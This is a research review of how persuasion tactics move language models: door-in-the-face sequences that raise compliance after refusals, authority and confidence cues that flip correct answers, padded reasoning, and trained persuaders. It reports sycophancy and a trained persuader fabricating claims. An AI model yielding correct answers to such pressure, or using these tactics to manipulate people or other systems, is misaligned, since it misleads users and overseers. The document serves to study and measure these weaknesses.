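Jordan used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. The user first made a larger request, demanding a full ranking presented as objectively correct. After the model responded, usually by refusing, the user asked the smaller question. Jordan compared the results with those from asking the smaller question directly, using ten conversations per question in each condition. An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models both classified it that way.

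| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

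All the changes except those for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are statistically significant. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but their rates were 64 points apart under the tactic. No rescaling that preserves order can remove this interaction, because the tactic raises compliance in one model and lowers it in the other.

Another condition helps to explain the split. The model first received a large request about an unrelated subject, so it had usually just refused something, but the user's next request wasn't a concession. In Opus 5, the unrelated request raised compliance by 16.8 points, and using a related one added another 19.7. In Haiku 4.5, the unrelated request lowered compliance by 30.5 points, and using a related one recovered 14.5 of them. The related request did better than the unrelated one in all nine models, and the difference was significant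 in seven. The tactic therefore seems to exploit a general weakness to concessions, while the effect of having just refused something depends on the model.

Recognition of the tactic probably doesn't explain the backfires. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned persuasion, although a reply may not include all of a model's reasoning.

The gains also depend on what the user wants. Jordan's 60 questions ask for opinions, and refusing to answer them may be overcautious. When Jordan tried the tactic on requests from public benchmarks, none of the six models showed a significant gain, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of the benchmark requests that models refused were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan had models rewrite 265 of these as requests for an explanation of the same topic and tried each rewrite four times. The models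 answered 263 of them every time. As with the simulated emergency doctors, the content of the request mattered more than the tactic.

Three of Jordan's models also appear in the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, where all seven principles raised compliance in all three. In Jordan's study, door-in-the-face produced no reliable gain in GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash and clearly lowered compliance in Haiku 4.5. Jordan used different requests and stricter scoring, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer who had seen all seven principles work on Haiku 4.5 would probably have expected door-in-the-face to work too.

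## Can tactics of different strength work through one threshold?

Tactics of different strength can work through one threshold, at least for factual questions asked in a single message. In this account, a model gives up a correct answer when the pressure outweighs its preference for that answer, and tactics differ in how much pressure they apply. Susceptibility could then be general even though an expert's endorsement works more than twice as well as a majority's. This account fits an experiment on 56 open models well, but it fits conversations and refusals less well.

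### Margin and push

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure the preference and the pressure separately. A model that has to choose between a true answer and a false one gives each a probability. Its truth margin is the gap between them on a log scale before any pressure:

$$S_0 = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}).$$

A margin of zero means that the model finds the two answers equally likely. If they are the only options, a margin of 0.5 gives the true answer a probability of 62%, and a margin of 3.5 gives it 97%. The experimenter then adds a tactic $t$, such as a claim that an expert favours the false answer, and measures the margin again as $S_t$. The push is the amount of margin lost, $S_0 - S_t$. The model flips to the false answer if the push exceeds the margin:

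$$S_0 - S_t > S_0.$$

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly, with margins of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The table shows how many answers flip under a weak tactic and a strong one, before and after training that adds 1 to every margin.

| Margins | Push of 1 | Push of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1 flips | 3 flip |
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0 flip | 2 flip |

The strong tactic flips every answer that the weak one flips, and two more. Thresholds differ between questions, but on any one question both tactics must overcome the same threshold. The extra margin from training protects against both tactics, although the training didn't target either.

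The flip condition is true by definition, since the push is whatever change the experimenter observes. It would hold even if models had separate weaknesses, with authority pushing hard on one and flattery on another. The middle position must therefore also assume that the tactics that push hardest on one model push hardest on the others. The margin helps predict flips only if the push doesn't grow proportionally as the margin grows. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a nearly identical formula, and a straight-line boundary between its two quantities sorts 73 to 90% of cases correctly.

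### The order of tactics in 56 models

De Marez and colleagues tested six families of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the true answer and one plausible false answer. They kept a question only if the model preferred the true answer without pressure and produced it at least once in 20 attempts when given no options. They then added one of 13 short texts to the prompt. Eight endorsed the false answer, and five were controls that endorsed nothing.

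| Added text | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers a bribe for it | 33% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| Controls that endorse no answer | below 1% |

In four of the controls, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. The fifth was a promise of a reward that didn't specify which answer would earn it. The identity claims had a tiny effect. This agrees with *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that a user's claimed authority made no difference, whereas "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "They believe".

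The controls don't show how much of the effect comes from the endorsement itself, because none of them names the false answer. Yao and colleagues included a control that names it, saying only that a certain letter was among the options. In their 13 models, this sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Different tactics may therefore look alike partly because they all name the same answer.

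Some tactics clearly worked better than others, and their order was much the same on most models. De Marez and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.93 between each model's order and the overall order. The broad tiers also kept their order in 52 of the 56 models. If each model had its own weak spot, bribes would work best on some and experts or confident users on others, and the correlation would be much lower.

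Models probably agree on which kinds of tactic are strong, but less closely than the correlation of 0.93 suggests. If the ranking included the controls, they would almost always come last, and the expected correlation would be about 0.71 even with the eight endorsements in random order. A correlation of 0.93 would then imply one of roughly 0.7 or more among the endorsements alone. Four of the eight endorsements are also the same tactic at rising levels of certainty, so their order is easy to predict.

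Newer models show similar agreement about which tactics work best within a single experiment. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) asked five reasoning models questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and pushed a wrong answer in the same message. In four of the five, a flat statement of the wrong answer worked best, followed in order by appeals to authority, social consensus, the user's belief and the user's conviction. The fifth model, Mistral Small 4, had a different order, with a correlation of 0.6 with the others. The models differed much more in how often they yielded. The flat statement worked 31% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 79% on GPT-5.4 mini.

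However, conviction was the weakest tactic in four of these models, whereas a very sure user was among the most persuasive in the 56-model study. Wording may explain the conflict, since Islam and colleagues found that paraphrasing could change the order of their weaker tactics. A particular set of prompts can rank in the same order across models even if the tactics behind them have no fixed order.

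### A general buffer with uneven protection

De Marez and colleagues also compared 23 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size and family, meaning versions that had been through all the developer's later training, including any preference training. The tuned models' margins were larger by a median of 10.75. Since this gain exists before any pressure, it is the same whichever tactic follows. The flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3% overall, but the size of the drop depended on the tactic. It was 9.1 percentage points for user beliefs, 6.3 for authority and only 0.7 for bribery.

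A general buffer can protect against some tactics more than others because a larger margin only saves answers that a tactic would have pushed just past the threshold. Suppose the four margins in the example were 0.5, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8. A push of 1 would flip one answer and a push of 3 would flip all four. Adding 1 to every margin would save one answer from the weak tactic and three from the strong one.

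In the real models, tuning also made answers move further under pressure, by a median of 1.75 for beliefs, 3.98 for authority and 3.25 for bribery. These increases were much smaller than the gain in margin, so a typical answer still became harder to flip, even under bribery. Near the threshold, though, gains and losses almost cancelled out. In 3,588 comparisons involving a bribe, tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had flipped, and flipped 301 that the base models had kept.

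Much of the extra push comes from a difference in scale. The tuned models' margins were spread almost four times as widely as the base models', so the same kind of pressure produced larger changes in log-probability. When De Marez and colleagues divided both measures by each model's own spread, tuning still raised the margin by 1.10 units, but the difference in push was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that instruction tuning acts as a "general buffer" and doesn't teach resistance to particular kinds of pressure.

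This comparison uses only 87 different questions. The overall reduction in flips holds up when the researchers resample the questions, but when they resample the pairs of models, the overall effect could be a decrease or an increase. Only the benefit against user beliefs holds up under both kinds of resampling.

The uncertainty remains mainly because tuning made some small models worse. De Marez and colleagues measured each model's flip rate under the tactic that worked best on it. The tuned version flipped less often in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models below 7 billion, this worst-case rate rose by a median of 42 points where tuning did harm and fell by only 9 where it helped. In the smallest models, the margin grew modestly, but the push also grew, even relative to the model's own scale. If the margin rises from 2 to 3 while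 the push rises from 1.5 to 3.5, for example, the push now exceeds the margin and the model flips.

For these reasons, De Marez and colleagues deny that factual sycophancy is "a single scalar property". Two models can have the same flip rate if one has small margins and pressure shifts it slightly, while the other has large margins and pressure shifts it a lot. Making the first model more certain might help a lot, whereas the second may need training that makes it less responsive to pressure. Flip rates can also hide progress. Among base models, the flip rate hardly changed with size, yet in 81% of comparisons the larger model had the higher margin after pressure. One score therefore can't describe both a model's certainty and its response to pressure, though this doesn't require a separate weakness for each tactic.

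The study is also limited because it gave models only two options, so they couldn't hedge, ask for evidence or give a partly correct reply. The models were all open and fairly small by current standards, so the thresholds of the largest closed models may work differently.

### When a larger margin stops protecting

A larger margin protects an answer well when the pressure comes with the question. Yao and colleagues separated margin from push in the same way. They sorted each model's correct answers by margin and tested the effect of "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. The margin was several times larger for the most firmly held answers than for the least firmly held, while the push differed by a factor of two or three at most. Models therefore flipped much less often when the margin was larger.

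When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, flip rates in models with post-training rose from 12–52% to 61–100%. OLMo-2's trained versions flipped on all of their highest-margin answers, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 flipped on nearly all of theirs. The margin still mattered for Qwen2.5, whose released version flipped on only about a quarter. A threshold could still fit the OLMo-2 results if the push grew with the margin, but then the margin would no longer help to predict a flip.

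The ranking of tactics by strength can also change when the pressure comes during a conversation, and the change differs between models. When Islam and colleagues moved the pressure to a second message, the success rate of an appeal to authority fell from 39% to 1% on Grok 4.2, while a flat statement still worked 31% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate of expressed conviction rose from 14% to 42%. A ranking that models share in single messages therefore does not reliably predict which tactic will work on a particular model in conversation.

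Other conversational experiments do find that models resist persuasion better when they are more certain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new wrong answer. On average across four sets of questions, models switched 11 to 28 percentage points more often when their earlier answers had varied. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 77% of the time when it had been uncertain and 7% when it hadn't.

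Models still switched on 10 to 29% of the questions they had answered identically every time, which Guo and colleagues call "pure sycophancy". But those answers could still have had limited margins. A hundred identical answers are compatible with a 3% chance of a different one, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.5, and a strong push could overcome that margin. In three of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, a professor's endorsement pushed the released version two to four units further than a bare mention of the answer did.

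Accuracy predicts resistance even less reliably. In Pokharel and Agrawal's multilingual experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, at 70% and 73% on the two tests, but abandoned 64% and 63% of its correct English answers when challenged. In Japanese it was less accurate, at 60% and 52%, but abandoned only 10% and 25% of its correct answers. Either its correct answers had smaller margins in English, or the same challenges exerted more pressure in that language.

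Raising every margin may also make a model more certain of its mistakes, not just its correct answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a large margin makes a wrong answer harder to correct. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found this trade-off in six methods for reducing conformity, which means adopting a wrong answer because several other speakers give it. Methods that made models better at resisting the group also made them less receptive to its corrections.

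### Opinions and challenges rank models differently

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a single threshold for all tactics. Huang and Zhang gave frontier models 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. After the model's verdict, the user either gave the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without giving an opinion. Each conversation also had a control version without the user's remark, so the researchers could subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

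The experiment used three opinions of varying confidence and three polite challenges of varying force. The ten models ranked similarly in susceptibility under different opinions (average correlation 0.82) and under different challenges (0.88). But the average correlation between rankings under an opinion and rankings under a challenge was −0.01. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts over the control, in percentage points, for a fairly confident opinion and a mild challenge.

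| | Opposing opinion | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini yields to an opinion far more than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, but it yields to a challenge far less. A model's margin on a story is the same whichever remark follows, so differences in margin can't explain this reversal. The models must differ in how strongly each kind of remark affects them. Susceptibility here is general within each kind of pressure but not across kinds, so a developer would need at least two scores to measure a model's susceptibility.

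The answer format affects how strong this conclusion is. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the correlation between the two kinds of pressure rose to 0.65. Part of that rise came from a shift towards "no" under pressure, and the correlation was 0.34 on a version of the measure that the shift couldn't inflate. The stories also had no agreed right answer, unlike the questions in the 56-model study.

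A challenge may prompt a model to recalculate as well as push it towards the other answer. Huang and Zhang also gave some models arithmetic problems and found that, under a mild challenge, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers was 65 points higher than the rate for correct ones. It often wrote the calculation out again and usually got it right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working. Recalculating can change the margin itself, because the new working gives the model more evidence about the answer.

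Tactics may also act on the same margin through separate internal signals. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed expertise. In three open model families, removing a direction associated with the source cut agreement with the wrong source by 65 to 80 points but affected agreement with the user much less. Removing the direction associated with the user reduced agreement with the user much more than agreement with the source. A developer could therefore weaken the effect of one tactic and leave the effect of the other almost intact.

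### Why tactics keep their order on facts but not on refusals

The 56-model study was likely to find similar rankings of tactics across models, because every tactic supported the same false answer to the same question and little varied except who endorsed it and how firmly. In tests of refusal, a tactic can change the request too, as when an appeal to unity also supplied a worthy purpose. The tactics would then rank differently for models with different rules about acceptable purposes, even if those models responded identically to the social part of the appeal. Wording and noise also make refusal rankings less reliable, so the different orders in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* are weaker evidence against a common threshold than they first appear.

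Training may be another reason. Base models already rank sources much as their released versions do, and different developers train on similar human text, so their models could easily learn similar habits of deference. Refusals come mostly from later training, in which each developer chooses its own policies and examples. To test this explanation, an experimenter could try the same tactics on factual questions and refusals in the same models. If it is right, the order of tactics should vary less across models on factual questions than on refusals.

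These explanations don't cover Jordan's door-in-the-face result, in which the tactic worked on some models and backfired on others. A larger margin can weaken a tactic or stop it from working, but can't make it backfire, so the tactic must have pushed those models in opposite directions.

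## Are models moved by arguments differently from social cues?

Language models respond to the quality of an argument, but also to its length, its repetition and the source it is attributed to. So far, little evidence suggests that arguments and cues work on them by separate routes, as the elaboration likelihood model proposes for people. Models are harder to persuade when they reason before answering. The two-route theory predicts this, but so do simpler explanations. The best test would vary a model's reasoning, the quality of the arguments and the strength of the cues together, and researchers seem to have run only parts of it.

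### A good argument should change a model's answer

Changing an answer in response to a good argument isn't a fault, so how often a model changes its answers means little on its own. Experimenters need to measure separately how often it abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured both with a test called DuET-PD. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and about safety. A scripted user then spent three messages arguing for a plausible wrong option if the model had been right, or for the correct option if it had been wrong. The table shows how often the models had switched answers by the end, averaged over seven persuasion techniques.

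| | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 71% | 64% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 86% | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted false answers to knowledge questions almost as often as true ones, so counting only the corrections it accepted would make it look open-minded. Misleading pressure roughly halved GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions, from 55.85% to 27.32%, even though it was the most robust of the nine models on those questions. On safety questions, GPT-4o resisted misleading messages but also rejected about three quarters of valid corrections. These models are now old, but evaluations still need to measure how often a model accepts valid corrections and how often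 it accepts misleading messages.

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues about a separate half of the questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on many pairs of responses to favour one response in each pair. One version learned only to defend right answers, while a second, with balanced training, also learned to accept corrections.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: abandoned | Safety: corrected | Safety: abandoned |
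|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Instructed to be cautious | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trained only to resist | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced training | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

The version trained only to resist almost stopped changing its answers. On safety questions, the model with balanced training abandoned far fewer right answers and accepted nearly as many corrections as before. The gain on knowledge questions was small, with accuracy after misleading pressure rising from 1.25% to 9.93%.

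The two subjects may differ because safe answers tend to resemble one another, so the model may have learned to recognise them, while knowledge questions offer no such shortcut. Balanced training also raised accuracy on safety questions from 72% to 89% before the model faced any pressure, while accuracy on knowledge questions stayed at about 37%. If this explanation is right, training improved the model's answers more than its judgement of arguments.

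### What a second route would predict

The reasoning that many models now write out before they answer is probably the closest thing they have to a person's careful thinking. Some models let the user switch it off, so experimenters can directly vary how much a model reasons. If this reasoning works like elaboration, the two-route theory predicts that switching it on should widen the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments, and reduce the effect of cues such as a prestigious source. The theory also predicts that a change of answer should last longer when it comes from an argument than when it comes from a cue.

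In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suggest that future research manipulate the target's route to persuasion. Their experiments used OpenAI's o3 as the persuader. In one, the target was a simple program that chose among three policy proposals and responded only to information about how well each one served its preferences. Flattery and credentials could not affect it, so in effect it had only a central route to persuasion.

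A persuader could still mislead this target without saying anything false. Moore and colleagues set up each game so that the target would choose the persuader's favourite proposal if it learned only two true facts, but a different proposal if it learned all the facts. Responding only to arguments therefore doesn't protect a listener from selective evidence.

When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it persuaded the program no more often than chance. But it was better than human persuaders at persuading people, and the difference was significant when o3 could see what each person knew and valued. Moore and colleagues think rhetoric helped make up for o3's poor planning. Their results concern human targets, though, and the same division between argument and rhetoric might not exist in models.

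### Reasoning makes models harder to persuade

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to talk one another out of correct answers to exam questions. Three of the models had reasoning that could be switched on and off. When the persuader sent only its final message, targets gave in 3.4 percentage points less often with reasoning on than off. When the persuader also sent the reasoning behind its message, the difference was 10.4 points.

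Sending that reasoning made persuaders more successful by about 21 points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text. The first four replacements below have simplified versions of the names they used.

| What accompanied the persuader's message | Target gave in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding with no meaning | 62.3% |
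| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| A different model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding persuaded the target models almost as much as real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion persuaded them more. Length therefore affects models much as the number of arguments can affect an inattentive person. But the targets also responded to content. Including another model's reasoning made a message less persuasive than including none, probably because that reasoning often supported a different answer from the message's.

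The 10.4-point protection against long messages seems to fit the second prediction, since reasoning helped most when the message carried a strong cue, but there are other possible explanations. The longer messages succeeded more often, which left more room for improvement, and they contained real arguments in which a careful target could find mistakes. A cleaner test would measure whether padding alone loses its effect when the target reasons first.

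Reasoning could also protect a model without changing how it weighs the message. A model that works through the question again may reach the right answer again, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did when a user challenged its arithmetic. This would make it harder to mislead by any tactic. The exam experiment can't distinguish this explanation from more careful weighing of the message, because the target always started with the right answer and the persuader always argued for a wrong one. If the target had started with a wrong answer, working through the problem again might have led it back to the same mistake, while weighing the message carefully should have made a sound correction more persuasive.

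Other ways of getting a model to reflect have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that telling models without built-in reasoning to think step by step made them only slightly harder to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, found that asking models to state their confidence made their beliefs erode faster, so asking a model to introspect apparently doesn't protect it the way working on the question does.

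### Better arguments persuade more, but so does a bare assertion

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, challenged eight models with arguments from other models that had answered the same questions differently. The arguments were honest attempts to answer the questions, and about half were right. Kim and Khashabi varied how much of each argument they showed the model, and in separate conditions replaced it with a casual remark.

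| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 |
| Formal, half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 |
| Formal, all of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 |
| "Are you sure?" and an answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 |
| "The answer should be" and an answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 |

More reasoning made a formal challenge more persuasive, whether or not the challenge was right. Whether it also helped the models tell good challenges from bad ones depends on the scale. The gap between good and bad changes widened from 15 points to 21, which suggests that the models gained something from reading the arguments. But the odds of abandoning a wrong answer were about 2.4 times the odds of abandoning a right one, both when the models saw the full reasoning and when they saw only the answer. By this measure,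 the reasoning did not make them more discerning.

Even when models saw only an answer, with no argument for it, they switched to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. This is probably because they were less confident in their initial answers when those were wrong. A gap between corrections and mistakes therefore doesn't prove that a model responds to the quality of arguments. To show that, an experimenter needs to find that the gap grows when the arguments get better.

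Kim and Khashabi also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the quality of both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale for 319 disagreements. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher when the target switched, and the target's own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it didn't. So models tend to side with the better argument, at least by another model's scores. Part of this link may come from correctness, because Gemini could have scored arguments higher for reaching the right conclusion.

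The casual assertion "The answer should be" was the most persuasive message, although it gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, confident style, but the formal messages also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis before choosing. That reminder could explain much of the 60-point gap between the two messages that gave only an answer. Isolating style would require including the reminder in both messages or neither.

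### Evidence and authority have similar effects

DuET-PD allows a more direct comparison of arguments and cues because every message stated the desired answer in the same way and then added one kind of appeal, except in the repetition condition, which had no added appeal. The first two columns average GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the last two average the seven open models, across both subjects.

| Added appeal | GPT models: corrected | GPT models: abandoned | Open models: corrected | Open models: abandoned |
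|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repetition) | 78% | 32% | 84% | 76% |
| Evidence | 86% | 41% | 83% | 74% |
| Logic | 85% | 40% | 84% | 73% |
| Institutional authority | 84% | 40% | 83% | 76% |
| Expert | 82% | 38% | 83% | 75% |
| Positive emotion | 80% | 34% | 80% | 66% |
| Negative emotion | 81% | 35% | 81% | 66% |

On the open models, no appeal did better than repetition, and emotional appeals did clearly worse at spreading false answers. On the two GPT models, evidence and logic were more persuasive than repetition, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models engage with the substance of an argument. But an institution's endorsement helped nearly as much. Evidence also worked about as well for false answers as for true ones. It raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 8.7 points and the rate at which they corrected wrong ones by 7.7. Measured in odds,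 evidence helped true answers slightly more, multiplying the odds of a switch by 1.7, compared with 1.5 for false answers. By either measure, the models already showed most of their ability to tell true from false when the user only repeated an answer.

The labels may make these appeals sound more different than they were. In the study's examples, which are about smoking, the evidence message uses a statistic from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the authority message cites the same agency. Two tactics that share so much content would naturally have similar effects.

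*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) separated the two more carefully. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale and then read a statement that contradicted their rating. The statement was attributed to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and backed by one of four levels of evidence, ranging from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. Each model saw all 16 combinations for every claim.

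None of the models moved much on plainly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. They moved more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. This fits the idea that a truth margin protects firmly held answers from every tactic.

Qi and Lerman also checked whether prestige could make up for poor evidence by comparing more and less prestigious sources that cited the two weakest kinds of study. Averaged over the 12 claims, GPT-4o moved further for the more prestigious source in 75% of these comparisons, compared with 46% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40% for Grok-3 and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. Models therefore seem to differ in how much a cue affects them, as they would have to if the weakness were specific to particular tactics. The comparison between models is rough because each model wrote its own contradicting statement.

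The study's summary measure ranks GPT-4o as the least persuadable of the four models, but this ranking doesn't show general resistance. The measure divides each shift by the product of the source's level and the evidence's level, so shifts caused by weak sources with weak evidence count most. A model that shifts mainly in response to a strong source, such as the World Health Organization, will therefore look resistant.

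Grok-3 differed on the claims about fasting and ketogenic diets, moving by roughly two points almost regardless of the source or the evidence. The contradiction itself seems to have caused most of that shift, which is similar to how well plain repetition works elsewhere.

Qi and Lerman switched off reasoning in Qwen. Rerunning the same 16 combinations with reasoning on would test the first two predictions directly. If Qwen has something like two routes, evidence should then matter more and the source less.

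Even in that experiment, the model would only read a description of strong evidence, and it couldn't check whether a trial took place. A sample size or p-value may persuade the model because it looks rigorous, in which case it works as a cue. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses pairs of documents that could help separate this effect from that of the evidence itself. In some pairs, the only difference is that one document has a narrower confidence interval and an added p-value.

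### Do changes made by argument last longer?

The experiment on persuasion propagation described earlier tested the third prediction indirectly. Jeong and colleagues asked a model for its stance again after eight unrelated questions. In two of the three models, authority and evidence produced lasting changes most often. In gpt-4.1-nano, 69% of trials with authority and 68% with evidence ended in a lasting change, compared with 44% and 46% in mistral-nemo-12b. The third model, llama-3.1-8b, shifted most without any tactic.

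These rates depend on both how often a tactic worked and how long its effect lasted, but the theory's prediction is about how long effects last. The table therefore gives the share of initial changes that remained after the eight questions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tactic | gpt-4.1-nano | mistral-nemo-12b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 85% |
| Logic | 75% | 92% |
| Evidence | 77% | 94% |
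| Authority | 77% | 87% |
| Urgency | 73% | 91% |
| Anchoring (opening with a reference point) | 73% | 88% |

In gpt-4.1-nano, changes made by authority lasted as well as those made by evidence, contrary to the prediction. In mistral-nemo-12b, changes made by evidence lasted somewhat better, but the seven-point gap could easily be chance, since the percentages imply fewer than 100 initial changes for each tactic. In llama-3.1-8b, almost no changes faded under any tactic, so the tactics could hardly differ.

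The design may also have hidden a real difference between arguments and social cues. After every persuasive message, Jeong and colleagues asked the model to state its agreement, restate the position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. These steps would encourage a person to think the message through and feel committed to the position. Because they followed every tactic, they could have made the effect of an appeal to authority last as long as that of an argument.

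Persistence also means something different in a model. People can keep an attitude after forgetting the message that produced it, but in these experiments the message stayed in the conversation and the model processed it again each time it answered. A closer match to the human experiments would delete the persuasive message, keep the model's own later replies, and then present a counter-argument. According to the theory, a change made through the central route should withstand the counter-argument better than one made through the peripheral route.

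According to the theory, such changes also predict behaviour better. Jeong and colleagues gave their agents web research and coding tasks after the persuasion. In web research, agents that had received a persuasive message took 56% longer than agents that had received a neutral one. The slowdown was similar whether or not the message had changed their stance. This shows that persuasive text can affect later work, but the tasks were unrelated to the subject of the message, so the experiment did not test the theory's prediction about behaviour.

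### What trained persuaders learn to say

Researchers can also train a persuader to find tactics that work. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), training raised a persuader's success rate from about 24% to over 93% against the model it practised on. Without further practice, it succeeded 83%, 79% and 25% of the time against three other models. As training progressed, its messages relied more on claims of credibility.

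The two high transfer rates suggest that several models, not just the persuader's training target, share a weakness to confident claims of credibility. The 25% rate could mean that the fourth model resists persuasion in general, or that it resists credibility claims but is weak to something else. The researchers could test this by training a new persuader against the fourth model. If training failed, that would point to general resistance, while success with quite different messages would be good evidence of a specific weakness.

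Transfer rates also depend on how easily each target is persuaded in general. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained against Qwen3-14B won acceptance from it 52% of the time. It did better against GPT-5.6 Luna (75%), which it had not trained against, and slightly worse against Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%). If the persuader had mainly learned the quirks of Qwen3-14B, it should have done best against that model. The targets seem to have differed more in overall susceptibility than in their response to what the persuader had learned.

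The drift towards credibility doesn't show that cues persuade models better than arguments do. The persuader had to defend false answers, for which good honest arguments are scarce, so training would favour whatever else worked. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for persuading raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six. Showing it honest strategies first helped, but the effect wore off with further training. To the target, a fabricated fact is an argument, so this persuader was exploiting the central route, if models have one. A fairer comparison would train one persuader to defend true answers and another to defend false ones, and check whether both drift in the same direction.

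Untrained models also differ widely in how well they resist persuasion by other models. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to persuade another over several turns of conversation. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. The reasoning model o4-mini was both persuasive and hard to persuade, in line with the finding that reasoning protects against persuasion.

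Some newer models barely move in such tests. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the estimated effect of persuasion on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini was exactly zero for every persuader with an estimate. With effects this low, the experiment can't show whether arguments and cues affect these models differently. Both models gave in to users in other experiments, so the result probably reflects the task as much as the models.

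### Do judges follow the better argument?

AI debate is a proposed way for people, or weaker models, to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so a judge that responds to arguments should tend to pick the true answer. A judge that responds mainly to confidence or length would favour whichever debater sounded more confident or wrote more.

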